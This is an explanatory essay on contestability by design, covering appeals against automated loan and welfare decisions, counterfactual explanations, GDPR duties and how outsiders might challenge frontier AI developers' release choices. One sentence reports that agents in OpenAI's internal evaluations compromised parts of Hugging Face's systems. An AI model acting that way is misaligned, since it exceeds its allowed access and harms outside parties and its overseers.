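# Contestability by design, from automated decisions to frontier AI developers

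## What it means to contest a decision

A decision is contestable if the people it affects can challenge it and may get it changed. Litigants have long been able to appeal against judgments, and candidates to dispute election results. In *Contestable Black Boxes*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020) describe contesting a decision as a well-established democratic right and ask what happens to it when software makes the decision.

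Interest in contestability grew as banks, employers and public agencies began using artificial intelligence (AI) to make decisions about individuals. European data-protection law gives people a right to contest some of these decisions, and in 2019 the Australian government proposed contestability as one of eight ethical principles for AI. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed 65 public submissions on the Australian proposal. Most submitters saw contestability as a protection for individuals, but they disagreed about whether it is a principle in its own right or only a means to others, such as fairness. Researchers also use the term "contestability by design", which means building ways to challenge decisions into a system and its organisation from the start.

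A newer debate concerns the companies that train the most capable AI models. Their decisions about what to build and when to release it can affect people who never applied for anything or received a refusal.

### A refused loan and a disputed release

An applicant asks a bank for a loan. A model calculates that her debt-to-income ratio is above the bank's limit, and the bank refuses her without any employee looking at the file. *Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) works through a case of this kind. The decision is the refusal, and the bank made it even if another company supplied the model, because the bank chose the limit and chose to act on the output. The applicant is the decision subject, meaning the person the decision is about. She can dispute a fact, such as whether she still owes a debt that the bank counted. She can also dispute a norm: if the bank justifies the limit as a way to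 keep customers out of debt they cannot afford, she may reply that a fair-lending rule should override a policy based on one ratio alone. If she wins on the fact, the bank runs her application again with the right figures, but it may have to change its policy for everyone if she wins on the norm.

In the second example, a frontier AI developer releases a new model, and outsiders think it tested the model poorly. The decision is the release, but it is harder to say who made it. At OpenAI, for instance, a safety committee of the board supposedly has an effective right to approve or halt releases, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that tracks the company's restructuring. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes the release as only the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which training environments the company filtered, which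 evaluations it ran and which incidents it classed as minor.

The people affected include the model's users and many others who never use it. A challenger might dispute whether the company ran the tests it had promised, or whether the results justified going ahead. A successful challenge could lead the company to publish a missing assessment, add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model, though it cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded.

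Disputes like this have already happened. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that the model was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk category on OpenAI's internal scale. In September the group alleged that OpenAI had not published the risk assessments it had committed to for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

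### Accountability

The applicant and the watchdog are both trying to hold someone to account. Much of the research on algorithms takes its definition of accountability from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens. Bovens defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

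The forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional tribunal or a journalist. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine or a veto over the decision, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. In many countries an ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints, has no power to punish but still often secures redress. For Bovens, some consequence must be possible, because otherwise the actor is merely supplying information. Transparency alone is also not enough, because a company can publish a report without any particular forum examining it.

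To contest a decision is to challenge it explicitly and demand reasons, a remedy or a change from those responsible. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 real cases and describe contestation as a way of seeking accountability. They treat the challengers themselves as the forum, the body to which decision-makers must answer, but this overstates the power that many challengers have. A loan applicant can question the bank, but she needs an ombudsman or a court to pass a judgement that the bank cannot ignore. Bovens had similar doubts about interest groups and public panels, which often lack any power to judge or sanction.

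The gap is wider for the disputed release. A watchdog can embarrass a developer with bad publicity, which is a kind of consequence, but cannot compel an answer. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that at most AI laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. They separate answerability, which a good record of decisions can provide, from accountability, which exists only if an explanation can lead to correction or sanction.

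The philosophers Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability more narrowly. On their definition, a decision is contestable if its subject receives information she can use to demand that it be revoked. The information has to show a serious enough possibility of error to warrant a review, but it does not have to prove that an error occurred. Whether an organisation should use the model at all is a separate question, which they call justification. There, they place the burden of showing that the model is reliable on developers and decision-makers. They separate the two questions because the evidence that supports using a model on a whole population differs from the evidence one person needs about her own case.

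The narrow definition works well for the loan but excludes the disputed release, because the release is not a decision about any one person. Only the wider definition covers both. The cases that Pi and colleagues collected suggest that the narrow definition also misses much of what people do in practice. Challengers often begin with a single harmful output and move on to the design of the system, the setting in which an organisation uses it or the way the organisation is run, and some contest the data centres.

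### Explanation, recourse, participation, complaint and resistance

An explanation of how someone reached a decision can be accurate and still leave open whether the rules allowed the decision. After Air Berlin went bankrupt, Lufthansa's automated pricing raised fares by up to 30 per cent, and Germany's competition authority investigated. Lufthansa first replied that the algorithm had acted autonomously, which the authority said was irrelevant. The authority cleared Lufthansa because the cheaper booking classes had sold out and the price range within each class was comparable to that of previous years. Aler Tubella and colleagues, who use the case, conclude that contesting a decision goes beyond explanation because it concerns whether the decision-maker followed the relevant rules in that instance.

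Recourse is what a person can change about their own situation to get a better decision next time. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, whom an employer's model has turned down. He would have got the job with one more year of experience. He would also have got it if he were white and everything else were the same. Kenji can act on the first fact by getting the experience. The second gives him grounds to contest the decision, since it suggests that the employer should not have rejected him. Recourse assumes that the past decision was sound, while contesting it assumes that it was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) draws the same contrast. The two purposes also require different information, because applicants usually cannot change the characteristics that an employer is not allowed to consider, such as race or age. If the employer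 discloses only the first fact, Kenji is left to spend a year adapting to a discriminatory rule.

Participation takes place before the decision. In September 2026 Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct for its models and invited public comment for six weeks. Anyone who sent in a comment was participating, while someone who later finds a Microsoft model breaking the code and demands that the company answer for it is contesting. Bovens separates consultation from accountability because consultation involves no justification, judgement or consequences, and Microsoft can receive a comment without changing its draft.

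Complaints are harder to separate from contestation, because people often contest a decision by complaining about it. The difference is what the person asks for. Suppose the loan applicant complains that the bank took six weeks to reply. The bank can apologise and speed up its service without changing its refusal. If she writes that the refusal rests on a debt she has repaid and asks the bank to look again, she is contesting the decision.

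People who resist a decision covertly make no demand of those responsible for it. For example, another applicant might learn where the limit is and move a debt into his brother's name before he applies. He may get the loan, but nobody at the bank has had to defend the limit, and it will still apply to the next person. Pi and colleagues treat such tactics separately because they do not usually create an accountability relationship. By contrast, the Google employees who openly protested against Project Maven, a military contract, put their demand to the people responsible, and their protests halted the work.

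### Reasons for wanting contestability

People want decisions to be contestable in order to correct errors, show respect for the person, support legitimacy, and limit power. These reasons often appear together, but they can call for different designs.

Contestability can help find errors. One of the Australian submissions warned that without it, a failing system can go undetected for long periods. But if finding errors is the only aim, the bank should not wait for unhappy applicants to come forward. Other submissions pointed out that individuals have trouble perceiving bias and cannot easily contest the data used in training, and recommended monitoring and audits as well as contestability. A bank that rechecked a random sample of its refusals every month might find more mistakes than one that only answered applicants' letters.

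Respect for the person requires a hearing, which random checks do not provide. On this view, the bank owes the applicant notice, reasons, a chance to reply and perhaps a human decision-maker. One submission claimed that every individual has a right to have a person make the final decision. National Australia Bank objected in its own submission that a human who remakes a decision may introduce bias, and that the results may not be reproducible. If the objection is right, the procedure that treats the applicant with more respect could also lead to more mistakes.

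If the aim is legitimacy, who conducts the review matters most. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) draws on Tyler's account of procedural justice, in which people accept decisions when they feel heard, see the process as neutral, are treated with respect and receive explanations they can understand. It therefore calls for an impartial review on a defined timeline, and for lessons from challenges to be used to improve the rules. A review inside the bank may be quicker, and the bank is well placed to reverse its own decision, but an applicant has little reason to regard the review as impartial.

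Limiting power requires an even stronger outsider. Bovens calls this the constitutional perspective and asks whether the forum can uncover abuse and impose sanctions strong enough to prevent it. Groups also matter more here. Diakopoulos notes that contestation is expensive and that coalitions can gather more resources than one person and keep up pressure for longer. Bovens also warns that the purposes of accountability can conflict. Judges who review legislation restrain those in power, but they may also override an elected parliament.

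For the disputed release, respect for the person gives less guidance, because the developer has not singled anyone out. If the aim is to correct errors, that would favour expert evaluators with access to the model before release. If the aim is to limit power, that would favour a body that can stop the release. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that the ability to check and the authority to stop currently belong to different parties, with no structure to connect them.

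### Frontier developers and directing authorities

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Legislators need a boundary that is easier to measure. California's AI safety law applies its main duties to AI companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more (Fortune, 2026), although revenue is only a rough guide to capability.

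Training and deployment choices are a developer's decisions about what data, goals and methods to train a model with, and when, to whom and with what safeguards to release or use it. They include decisions about use inside the company, which can harm outsiders without any public release. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations compromised parts of the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

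A directing authority is a body that can decide which option another organisation takes, as well as whether a choice that organisation has made may stand. A ministry that set a bank's limits and picked its borrowers would be a directing authority, but a court that cancels the loan refusal and sends the application back to the bank is not. Similarly, a regulator that held back a model until the developer had run the tests it promised, and left everything else to the company, would not be directing the company's work. It would be if it also chose the training data and the launch date.

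Bovens draws a related line between accountability and control, by which he means "having power over" someone, for example through orders given in advance. The line is not always clear, because he counts a veto among the consequences an actor may face, and a body that vetoes every option except one has in effect made the choice. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) records that the federal government suspended Anthropic's model Mythos 5 in June 2026, the month it launched. A suspension by itself rules out one option. Whether it amounts to direction depends on what the government requires before lifting it.

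The difference matters because great power over AI may be unsafe in anyone's hands. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that human control of artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with broad human-level abilities or better, would concentrate power to an unparalleled degree. On that argument, plausibly nobody deserves so much trust, and that would include officials as well as executives. Spreading access widely does not guarantee safety either. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the consequences of concentration and of diffusion both depend on accountability, contestable decisions, institutional constraints and how authority is distributed in practice.

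Can people outside a frontier developer challenge its training and deployment choices before a forum that can demand reasons, pass judgement and impose consequences? Can that forum be powerful enough to get those choices changed without becoming an authority that directs the developer?

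## Building the means of challenge into an AI system

Contestability by design is meant to ensure that an organisation can act on a challenge to an automated decision. When an applicant challenges a bank's decision, an employee can find her file and ask a colleague what the model did. But if the bank kept no record of the figures the model used, or gave nobody the authority to overrule it, the employee can do little more than apologise.

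### From a psychotherapy tool to a legal dialogue

*Designing contestability* (Hirsch, Merced and colleagues, 2017) proposed contestability as a principle for systems that evaluate human behaviour. Hirsch's team was designing software to assess and train psychotherapists. According to Lyons and colleagues, the team thought people scored by the software should be able to correct its errors and record a disagreement, especially if someone might use the score as a blunt assessment. The team suggested four strategies: testing the model to make it more accurate, making its output legible through explanations and confidence scores, training the users, and monitoring for systemic problems.

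The therapist in this case is an expert who both uses the system and is judged by it, but may still find it difficult to disagree with software. In a follow-up, *It's hard to argue with a computer* (Hirsch, Soma and Merced, 2018), 21 counsellors held mock sessions while a machine-learning system coded what they said, for example as open questions or unsolicited advice.

Marco Almada's *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019) considers people affected by automated decisions, such as loan applicants who never see the bank's software. European data-protection law gives them a right to human intervention in some automated decisions, but Almada found it unclear whether the right covered only decisions with no human involvement or every decision that automated processing effectively shapes. He also warned that people might lack the information to use the right, and that the person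 who intervened might add new biases. He concluded that the means of contesting a decision must be a requirement at each stage of a system's life. In a passage quoted in *Designing for Contestation* (2021), he said systems should at least let users and third parties effectively seek human intervention. He also suggested including a representative sample of the people affected in the design process, so that they could spot risks early.

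Sarra (2020) objected in *Put Dialectics into the Machine* that human intervention is not enough. An employee can check that the software ran correctly and confirm the refusal without engaging with the applicant. Sarra traces the word "contest" to the *litis contestatio* of Roman law, the point in a trial when the parties fixed the terms of their dispute before witnesses. On this reading, contesting a decision means making an argued defence that the other side must answer, and the exchange must end in a judgement. The organisation therefore has to hear the person, consider their evidence and decide impartially.

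Like Aler Tubella and colleagues, Sarra separates how a machine reached a result from why the result is acceptable. A list of a neural network's weights describes the "how" but may be useless in a dispute. The "why" can include why the organisation chose to automate at all. How much of each the organisation must explain depends on what the person is disputing, so it cannot give everyone the same explanation.

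Sarra demands more than Almada, whose minimum is a route to a person, and wants something close to a small tribunal inside every organisation that automates important decisions. A bank that refuses thousands of loans a week would find that expensive, but Sarra answers that the bank also benefits greatly from the automation.

### Five features and six practices

*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, 2022) turns these ideas into a framework of five features for a system and six practices for developing one. The framework's "human controller" is the person who operates the system or answers for its decisions, such as a loan officer.

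| Feature | Who it connects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | Developers create them to constrain the system | A separate outside system that challenges decisions; formal limits on what the system can do |
| Interactive controls | Controllers correct or override the system; decision subjects also use them to contest | Correcting an output; adding local information; feeding corrections back into training |
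| Explanations | Decision subjects use them to understand and contest a decision | A traceable chain of decisions; a sandbox for trying different inputs; a justification |
| Intervention requests | Decision subjects, or third parties acting for them, appeal to a controller | Human review; live conversation; representation; collective action |
| Tools for scrutiny | Decision subjects and third parties inspect the system | Documentation; formal proofs; performance comparisons; assurances that keep sensitive details hidden |

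The practices follow the life of the system, from the first business plan to monitoring after launch.

| Practice | Stage | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ex-ante safeguards | Business and use-case development | Developers anticipate harms, set acceptance criteria or seek certification |
| Agonistic development | Design and procurement of data | Developers and the people affected argue over design choices |
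| Quality assurance during development | Building and testing | Developers gather feedback, work to prevent bias and try the system in realistic settings |
| Quality assurance after deployment | Deployment and monitoring | Developers watch for bias and misuse, and learn from corrections and appeals |
| Risk mitigation | Throughout | Developers educate users and limit where the system operates |
| Third-party oversight | Throughout | Auditors and trusted intermediaries examine the system, if necessary in a secure environment |

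"Agonistic", a term from political theory, describes an approach that treats conflict as useful. A bank using this approach would let debt advisers challenge its lending limit before launch, and would not expect everyone to agree.

The framework synthesizes earlier literature, most of it theoretical. Two years later, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2024) acknowledged in *Envisioning Contestability Loops* that researchers had evaluated little of this knowledge with practitioners. The framework is therefore better read as a checklist of plausible measures than as a tested method.

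### The refused loan, step by step

Suppose the bank's limit on debt payments is 40 per cent of income. The model counts payments of €1,320 a month against an income of €3,000, which makes 44 per cent. But €240 of that is for a car loan the applicant paid off in the spring. Without it her ratio is 36 per cent, and she qualifies.

A built-in safeguard might catch the mistake before she hears anything. The bank could run every refusal through a second system that checks the debts independently, and hold the letter back if the two results differ. This works only if the second system has better data, because two systems that rely on the same out-of-date credit record will make the same mistake.

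When a bank uses software to refuse an applicant, it has to tell her that she was refused, that software made the decision, and how she can challenge it. People can easily drop out at this stage. *Designing for Contestation* recounts the researcher Myers West's survey of social media users about content moderation, in which 245 respondents had not appealed. Some did not know how to, and others expected no response.

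The next step is to explain the decision. The applicant cannot tell whether anything went wrong if the letter mentions only a failed affordability check, but she will probably notice the car loan at once if it lists the ratio, the limit and the debts the bank counted. The bank needs to store these figures as they stood on the day of the decision, because the credit record may change afterwards.

She can then use an interactive control on the bank's website to mark the car loan as repaid and upload the closing statement, and the system recalculates her ratio as 36 per cent. That could resolve a dispute over a plain factual error within minutes. The bank will still want to verify the document, since an applicant who still owes the money has a strong reason to claim that she has repaid it.

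If the bank doubts the statement, the applicant makes an intervention request. A loan officer looks at the figures, the statement and the lending rule, and talks to her, perhaps with a debt adviser on the line. To meet Sarra's standard, the officer must respond to the applicant's argument and give a decision with reasons. The officer also needs the authority to reverse the refusal, and in this case does so. As part of its quality assurance, the bank then searches for other applicants whose repaid loans it counted.

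The case is harder if the debt is real and the applicant objects to the limit itself. A loan officer who can correct a figure usually cannot rewrite the bank's lending policy. The framework's tools for scrutiny could help. For example, a consumer group might use the bank's documentation and repayment records to check whether borrowers at 44 per cent default more often. But unless a regulator or court can intervene, the bank still decides whether to change the limit.

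### What people say they need

The Australian government received more than 130 submissions on its ethical principles and published 116. Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 of them, which the first author selected because they mentioned contesting, appeals, redress or related terms.

The submissions left four matters for a government to settle, or for the decision-maker if the government does not: what people can contest, who can contest it, who is accountable, and what type of review they get. Opinions differed on each. The draft principle let people challenge the "use or output of the algorithm". Microsoft thought "algorithm" too narrow and preferred "AI system", and other submitters wanted people to be able to challenge training data and decision rules. Several favoured class actions, because a system is more likely to harm people as members of a group than as individuals. Victoria's information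 commissioner wanted to extend the right to people an algorithm might affect in future. Adobe warned that compulsory internal review could burden small businesses.

Most submitters pictured an appeal after the decision, much like those that already exist for human decisions, and only a few considered building a means of challenge into the system itself. This may be partly because most submissions came from academia and the private sector, including many from organisations likely to run appeals processes one day, and few came from the people most exposed to automated decisions.

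For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025), Yurrita, Verma and colleagues interviewed 21 potential decision subjects in the summer of 2023. All had rented out their homes to short-term visitors, and equal numbers had low, medium and high AI literacy. The interviews used a scenario based on a system that Amsterdam had designed to rank reports of illegal holiday rentals but had not put into use by January 2024.

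Each participant read a fictional letter that appeared to come from the city where their rental was. It said officials had found that the home was being rented illegally, warned of a possible penalty of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by phone. They then received an information sheet about the system, which listed the features that had raised their risk score. For example, the street code had added 3.87, and a field recording whether the informant was anonymous had added 2.5.

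The people the system had flagged all wanted first to know why, whatever their knowledge of AI, and the scores did not tell them. "There has to be a concrete reasoning behind it, just give me that reasoning," one said. They wanted to know which rule they had supposedly broken and what the evidence was. An organisation that gives challengers only a list of influential features is therefore unlikely to satisfy them, because the list describes the model's calculation and contains little about the alleged offence.

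What people would contest depended on their situation. Those who imagined they had rented out the home with a licence would simply show it. Some questioned the system itself only when they imagined they had never rented out the home, because that is hard to prove. Participants with low AI literacy mostly saw no use for details of how the system worked, while those with experience of AI fairness wanted to examine the development process and the choice of data.

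The participants generally preferred a human reviewer, mainly because they thought a person could deal with unclear cases and change the result. Many also wanted a third party with legal and technical knowledge to ask questions for them. They thought challenging the whole system was more feasible for a group, partly because people who compared their cases might find a pattern of errors.

Participants also broadly agreed that correcting the system's mistakes was not their job, and some wanted compensation for the time it would take. One participant proposed that the city contact people before issuing a warning, explain its suspicion and listen to the reply. In the loan example, the bank would ask about the car loan before refusing the application, and the applicant might never need to appeal.

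Yurrita and colleagues studied a small group's reactions to an imagined letter, and recruited some of the participants through personal contacts. People with a home to let may also find it easier to argue with a city government than people who depend on welfare payments would, for example. The findings are more useful for showing what a standard appeal form leaves out than for estimating how many people want each kind of help.

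### The employee who approves the output

At many organisations, an employee signs off on the model's recommendation, but the signature adds little if the employee cannot dispute it. In *Shaping Our Tools*, Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli (2019) discussed doctors who use software to support clinical decisions, and argued that contestable systems would do more than existing laws and professional standards to keep professionals actively engaged.

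*Design for operator contestability* (Veluwenkamp and Buijsman, 2025) extends the idea to operators of autonomous systems more generally. An operator needs access to the reasons that bear on a decision and the authority to act on them. The paper proposes building in "defeaters", philosophers' term for considerations that undermine a conclusion. A loan officer might see a warning that the credit record is eight months old, which weakens the evidence for the refusal, or a closing statement for the car loan, which directly contradicts it.

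Giving an employee formal authority to overrule an automated system may not be enough. Sarra describes an employee who oversees a machine that usually outperforms people. The employee can confirm its decision without explanation, but changing it means explaining to the organisation why such an efficient system is wrong this time. Sarra expects the employee to confirm every time. A company could even instruct a qualified executive to do so, and then claim that a human had made the decision. Sarra proposes that people should still be able to contest a decision that an employee has merely confirmed.

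The operator's interests can also differ from the applicant's. A loan officer with a daily quota may welcome a system that is easy to override when it is slow or inconvenient, but show no interest in an applicant's objection. Contestability for operators therefore helps the people affected by decisions only if the organisation gives operators time and a reason to listen to them.

### A fault in a purchased model

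So far the bank has controlled everything that needed correcting, but often it will not, because several companies may contribute to one decision. Balayn, Pi and colleagues (2024) call this the "many hands problem" in *From Stem to Stern*, a research workshop proposal that sets an agenda but does not offer a solution. They ask who is responsible for responding to a challenge. They would also look further up the supply chain, at poor working conditions, the improper collection of personal data and the environmental costs of data centres.

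Suppose the bank buys access to a general-purpose language model and uses it to read applicants' bank statements. The model tends to misread the final payment on a loan as a regular instalment, which is how the car loan entered the calculation. The applicant complains, the loan officer sees the error and the bank reverses its refusal, so the process has worked for her.

The fault is still in the model. The bank can add its own check or stop using the model for this task, but it cannot retrain the model and may not be able to find out what in the training caused the error. Other lenders that use the model may be making the same mistake. The applicant has no contract with the supplier, which made no decision about her and may never hear of her complaint. If the supplier has since updated the model, the bank may not be able to reproduce the error.

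One submission to the Australian consultation argued that accountability should rest with those who can fix the problem or compensate for it. In this example, the bank can fix the decision, but only the supplier can fix the model. The bank therefore has to remain answerable to the applicant, or each company will refer her to the other. The bank also needs a contract that requires the supplier to respond when it reports a fault. A large bank may be able to negotiate such a term, but a small lender probably has to accept the supplier's standard conditions.

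Even a good contract would cover only faults that a customer notices and cares about. The supplier's wider choices, such as which data to train on or whether the model was ready for release, do not appear as errors in any one person's loan file.

### Scoring contestability

A buyer or regulator might want to compare systems without working through every feature in this way. In *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025), Moreira and colleagues propose a Contestability Assessment Scale, which combines more than twenty quantitative criteria into one measure. They apply it to case studies from several fields to find where existing systems fall short.

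Criteria of this kind can reveal gaps that a general promise of fairness would hide, because it is easy to check whether a bank notifies people, records its decisions and replies within a set time. But in any composite score, a high mark on one criterion can make up for a low mark on another. A bank with clear letters, a fast website and polite reviewers might score well even if its reviewers had no authority to reverse a refusal. It would be safer to treat some criteria, such as that authority, as conditions that a system must meet before it receives a score at all.

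### Who decides what can be appealed

A company that designs its own appeal channel also decides what people can appeal. A bank, for example, might accept disputes about figures but not about its lending limit, and then truthfully report that it resolves every appeal it receives.

Lyons and colleagues point out that the decision-maker sets the scope of the process for challenging a decision where governments give no direction. They quote the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who asks whether a company whose interests differ from its users' can provide adequate process and fair results. The company also controls the explanation of the decision and could word it in a way that discourages challenges.

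An appeal channel can also help keep a bad system in place. For four years Australia's government used automated matching of welfare and tax records to issue debt notices, a scheme now known as robodebt. It pressed people to prove that they did not owe the money, although the law required the government to prove that they did. An administrative tribunal overturned some people's debts, including on grounds that applied to the whole system. The government kept using the system, and conceded that it was unlawful only after a class action. The tribunal was independent of the agency that issued the notices, but that was not enough to end the scheme. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group, governments have cited the existence of appeals to resist oversight and reform.

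Defenders of internal channels can reply that going to court is slow and expensive. Sarra sees the internal process as a faster, less formal addition to the courts. Alfrink's framework includes outside oversight and tools that third parties can use without waiting for an individual appeal.

These replies justify having an internal channel, but not letting the company decide its scope. Good design can make a challenge cheaper and quicker, and preserve the records that an outside body will need later. But unless someone else can set or review the scope, the company can still exclude its most important choices. For example, a frontier developer could build an excellent appeals process for users whose accounts it has suspended, and still give nobody a way to dispute the release of a model.

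## What a challenger needs to know

An appeal channel, even one with a wide scope, is of little use to people who cannot tell what went wrong. The usual remedy is to explain the decision, but an explanation can be accurate and satisfy the law without giving them any grounds to dispute it.

### Explanation and justification

*Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) summarises Henin and Le Métayer's distinction between explaining a decision and justifying it. An explanation describes how the system works. A justification appeals to a norm outside the system, such as a law or an ethical rule, to show that the outcome is good.

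A bank explains a loan refusal when it tells the applicant that her income is too low to cover the instalments. She may accept this and still ask who chose the minimum income, and why. If the bank answers that the minimum follows regulators' guidelines, it starts to justify the refusal. She can dispute that claim, because she can check whether the guidelines contain such a minimum.

Tajouri and colleagues think a justification succeeds if the person finds the reasons acceptable, even when the outcome is bad for her, and that it doesn't need an outside norm. They admit that this leaves room for manipulation. A company that rejects job applicants from outside a rich neighbourhood could claim to be supporting the local economy, which sounds reasonable but may conceal discrimination. Henin and Le Métayer's version is therefore more useful to a challenger, who can compare a decision with a published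 rule without judging whether the company is sincere.

The philosophers Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that understanding why a decision is correct helps people contest it more than seeing an algorithm's inner workings does. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolarova and Schmude, 2025) makes a similar case for telling people about the norms and purposes behind a system.

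### A refusal based on the wrong debt

Suppose a bank approves a loan if twice the applicant's income minus her debt is at least 50, with all figures in thousands of euros. Its records show an income of 40 and a debt of 35. Her score is 2 × 40 − 35 = 45, so the bank refuses. But the debt record is out of date, and she now owes 25. With the right figure, her score would have been 55, and the bank would have approved the loan.

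The bank sends her a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the result. Software can find one without examining the model's inner workings, by searching for a small change to the recorded figures that turns the refusal into an approval. The bank tells her that she would have got the loan with a debt of 30. This is true, because 80 − 30 = 50. But the explanation relies on the figures on file and does not reveal that one of them is wrong.

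If she knows that she owes 25, she will see that she is already below 30 and that the bank must have made a mistake. But the bank could have told her just as truthfully that she needed an income of 42.5, because 85 − 35 = 50. That explanation would hide the error, and she might spend a year trying to earn more. Software that looked for the smallest change to a single figure would select it, because raising her income by 2.5 is a smaller change than lowering her debt by 5.

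Huang and Grote describe a similar case, in which a bank refuses an applicant a mortgage because of a mistake in her record. Whether a counterfactual exposes the mistake depends largely on chance. They point out that the bank could simply show her the record and ask whether it is right.

### What counts as a wrong decision

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (May 2026) formally sets out what a challenger has to prove. It takes the decision-maker's aims as given and compares the actual decision with two that the decision-maker should have made. In the table, *y* is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she would not, *x* is her true figures, and *τ* is the probability of repayment that the bank requires.

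| Decision | The bank approves if | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | *y* = 1, so she would in fact repay | Nobody can know yet |
| Epistemically correct | *p*(*x*) > *τ*, where *p* is the true probability of repayment for someone with her figures | Approval, if the bank's formula is sound |
| Actual | *p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ*, where *p̂* is the model's estimate and *x̃* the recorded figures | Refusal |

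A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from the normatively correct one, and epistemically contestable if it differs from the epistemically correct one. If a bank lends to someone who then unexpectedly loses her job, it has made a normative error but perhaps not an epistemic one, because it accepted some risk when it chose *τ*.

The paper then finds that standard explanations do not get a challenger to either level. Suppose the applicant thinks that someone who owes 35 and someone who owes 30 are similar enough that they should receive the same answer. If she is right, the counterfactual shows that the bank made a mistake about one of them, but not which one. The mistake may have been giving the other person the loan.

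Two other popular methods have the same weakness. LIME fits a simple model to the system's behaviour around one person's data, and might show that a higher income lowers her chances. If that makes no sense, the system's estimate is wrong for somebody like her, but not necessarily for her. Anchors finds conditions that are nearly always enough for the model to reach a particular result, such as refusing people whose debt is above 30. She may think that such a condition shouldn't be enough, but again the error could be in a similar case rather than hers. Most models make some errors of this kind, so finding one is a weak reason to reverse a particular decision.

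### Evidence that should change a decision

The same paper identifies three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal by the decision-maker's own standards.

Incorrect feature values, meaning wrong information about the person, are the most straightforward grounds for a challenge. If the applicant proves that she owes 25 and the model approves her at 25, the bank should change its decision. This argument assumes that the model is sound, but a bank that denied this would be questioning the tool it relies on. To make the argument, she needs to see the recorded figures and have what the paper calls "what-if" access, a limited chance to run the model with other inputs.

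Neglected overruling evidence is information that the model never considers. Suppose the applicant really does owe 35 but has savings of 60. The bank's formula ignores savings, so it may misjudge her even though its calculation is correct. The paper proves that an ideal predictor makes no more errors on average when it has more information. Real banks have no such predictor covering every applicant's extra facts, so she has to persuade someone that her savings matter, and the outcome is negotiated.

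Predictive multiplicity occurs when equally good models give different predictions for the same person. The bank might train 100 models on the same data, varying only choices such as the random starting point, and find that all are about equally accurate but 70 would refuse the applicant and 30 would approve her. Either the 70 or the 30 are wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong.

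That is a weaker ground for reversal than a wrong debt figure. The guaranteed chance of error is the smaller of the two shares, so it cannot exceed 50 per cent. It can show that the applicant's result depended heavily on which model the bank chose, but not that the refusal was probably wrong. It is a better reason for a second look, or for a human decision, than for automatic approval.

### Choosing among true counterfactuals

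Huang and Grote set a lower bar in their August 2026 paper, asking only for enough evidence to trigger a review. The right counterfactual can provide that evidence, such as the fact that an employer's model would have accepted Kenji, a job applicant, if he were white.

Finding that counterfactual may be hard. A model might reject a black woman, and also reject a white woman or a black man with the same record, but accept a white man. Testing a change of race and a change of sex separately would miss this. With five such characteristics, each with one alternative, there are 31 combinations to test. An employer that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can also leave out the damaging ones, which Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call "explanation hacking".

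A counterfactual can also be useful when nothing improper has happened. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model rates Yaojun, a vegan, at high risk of chronic fatigue, and he learns that the rating would have been lower if he ate meat. The link is plausible for most people because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder, and his problem is too much iron. The counterfactual told him which pattern the model relied on. His diagnosis explains why that pattern does not apply to him, which makes it overruling evidence in the terms of the May paper.

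Huang and Grote therefore want people to be able to put their own questions to a model several times, with help from a case worker who knows the field and earlier disputes. They accept that this would cost money and that the number of questions would have to be limited. Repeated queries can leak other people's data or let someone reconstruct the model. For example, anyone who knew that the bank's score was a weighted sum of income and debt plus a constant could work out the formula from three well-chosen queries that returned the score.

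The two papers agree that a single counterfactual chosen by the organisation is not enough, and that people should be able to check their data and test alternatives. They disagree more about whether the organisation will want to correct its mistakes. The May paper assumes that it will, because a bank wants to lend to people who will repay. Huang and Grote expect an organisation to have reasons for hiding its errors, since admitting them can bring liability or a loss of trust. The May paper's assumption is reasonable when the mistake is a wrong figure in one file, but an employer that has discriminated against hundreds of applicants is unlikely to disclose the evidence voluntarily.

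Neither account offers much help to an applicant who thinks the required score of 50 is too high. The May paper sets aside disputes about the decision-maker's norms, and Huang and Grote's narrow definition leaves out questions about the model as a whole.

### What the law requires organisations to explain

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations that take solely automated decisions with significant effects to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 13 applies when the organisation collects data from the person, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, such as from a credit agency. Both duties usually arise before any decision, so the information tends to be general. Article 15 lets people request the information themselves, including after a decision, and entitles them to a copy of their personal data. Article 22 gives them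 the right to contest the decision.

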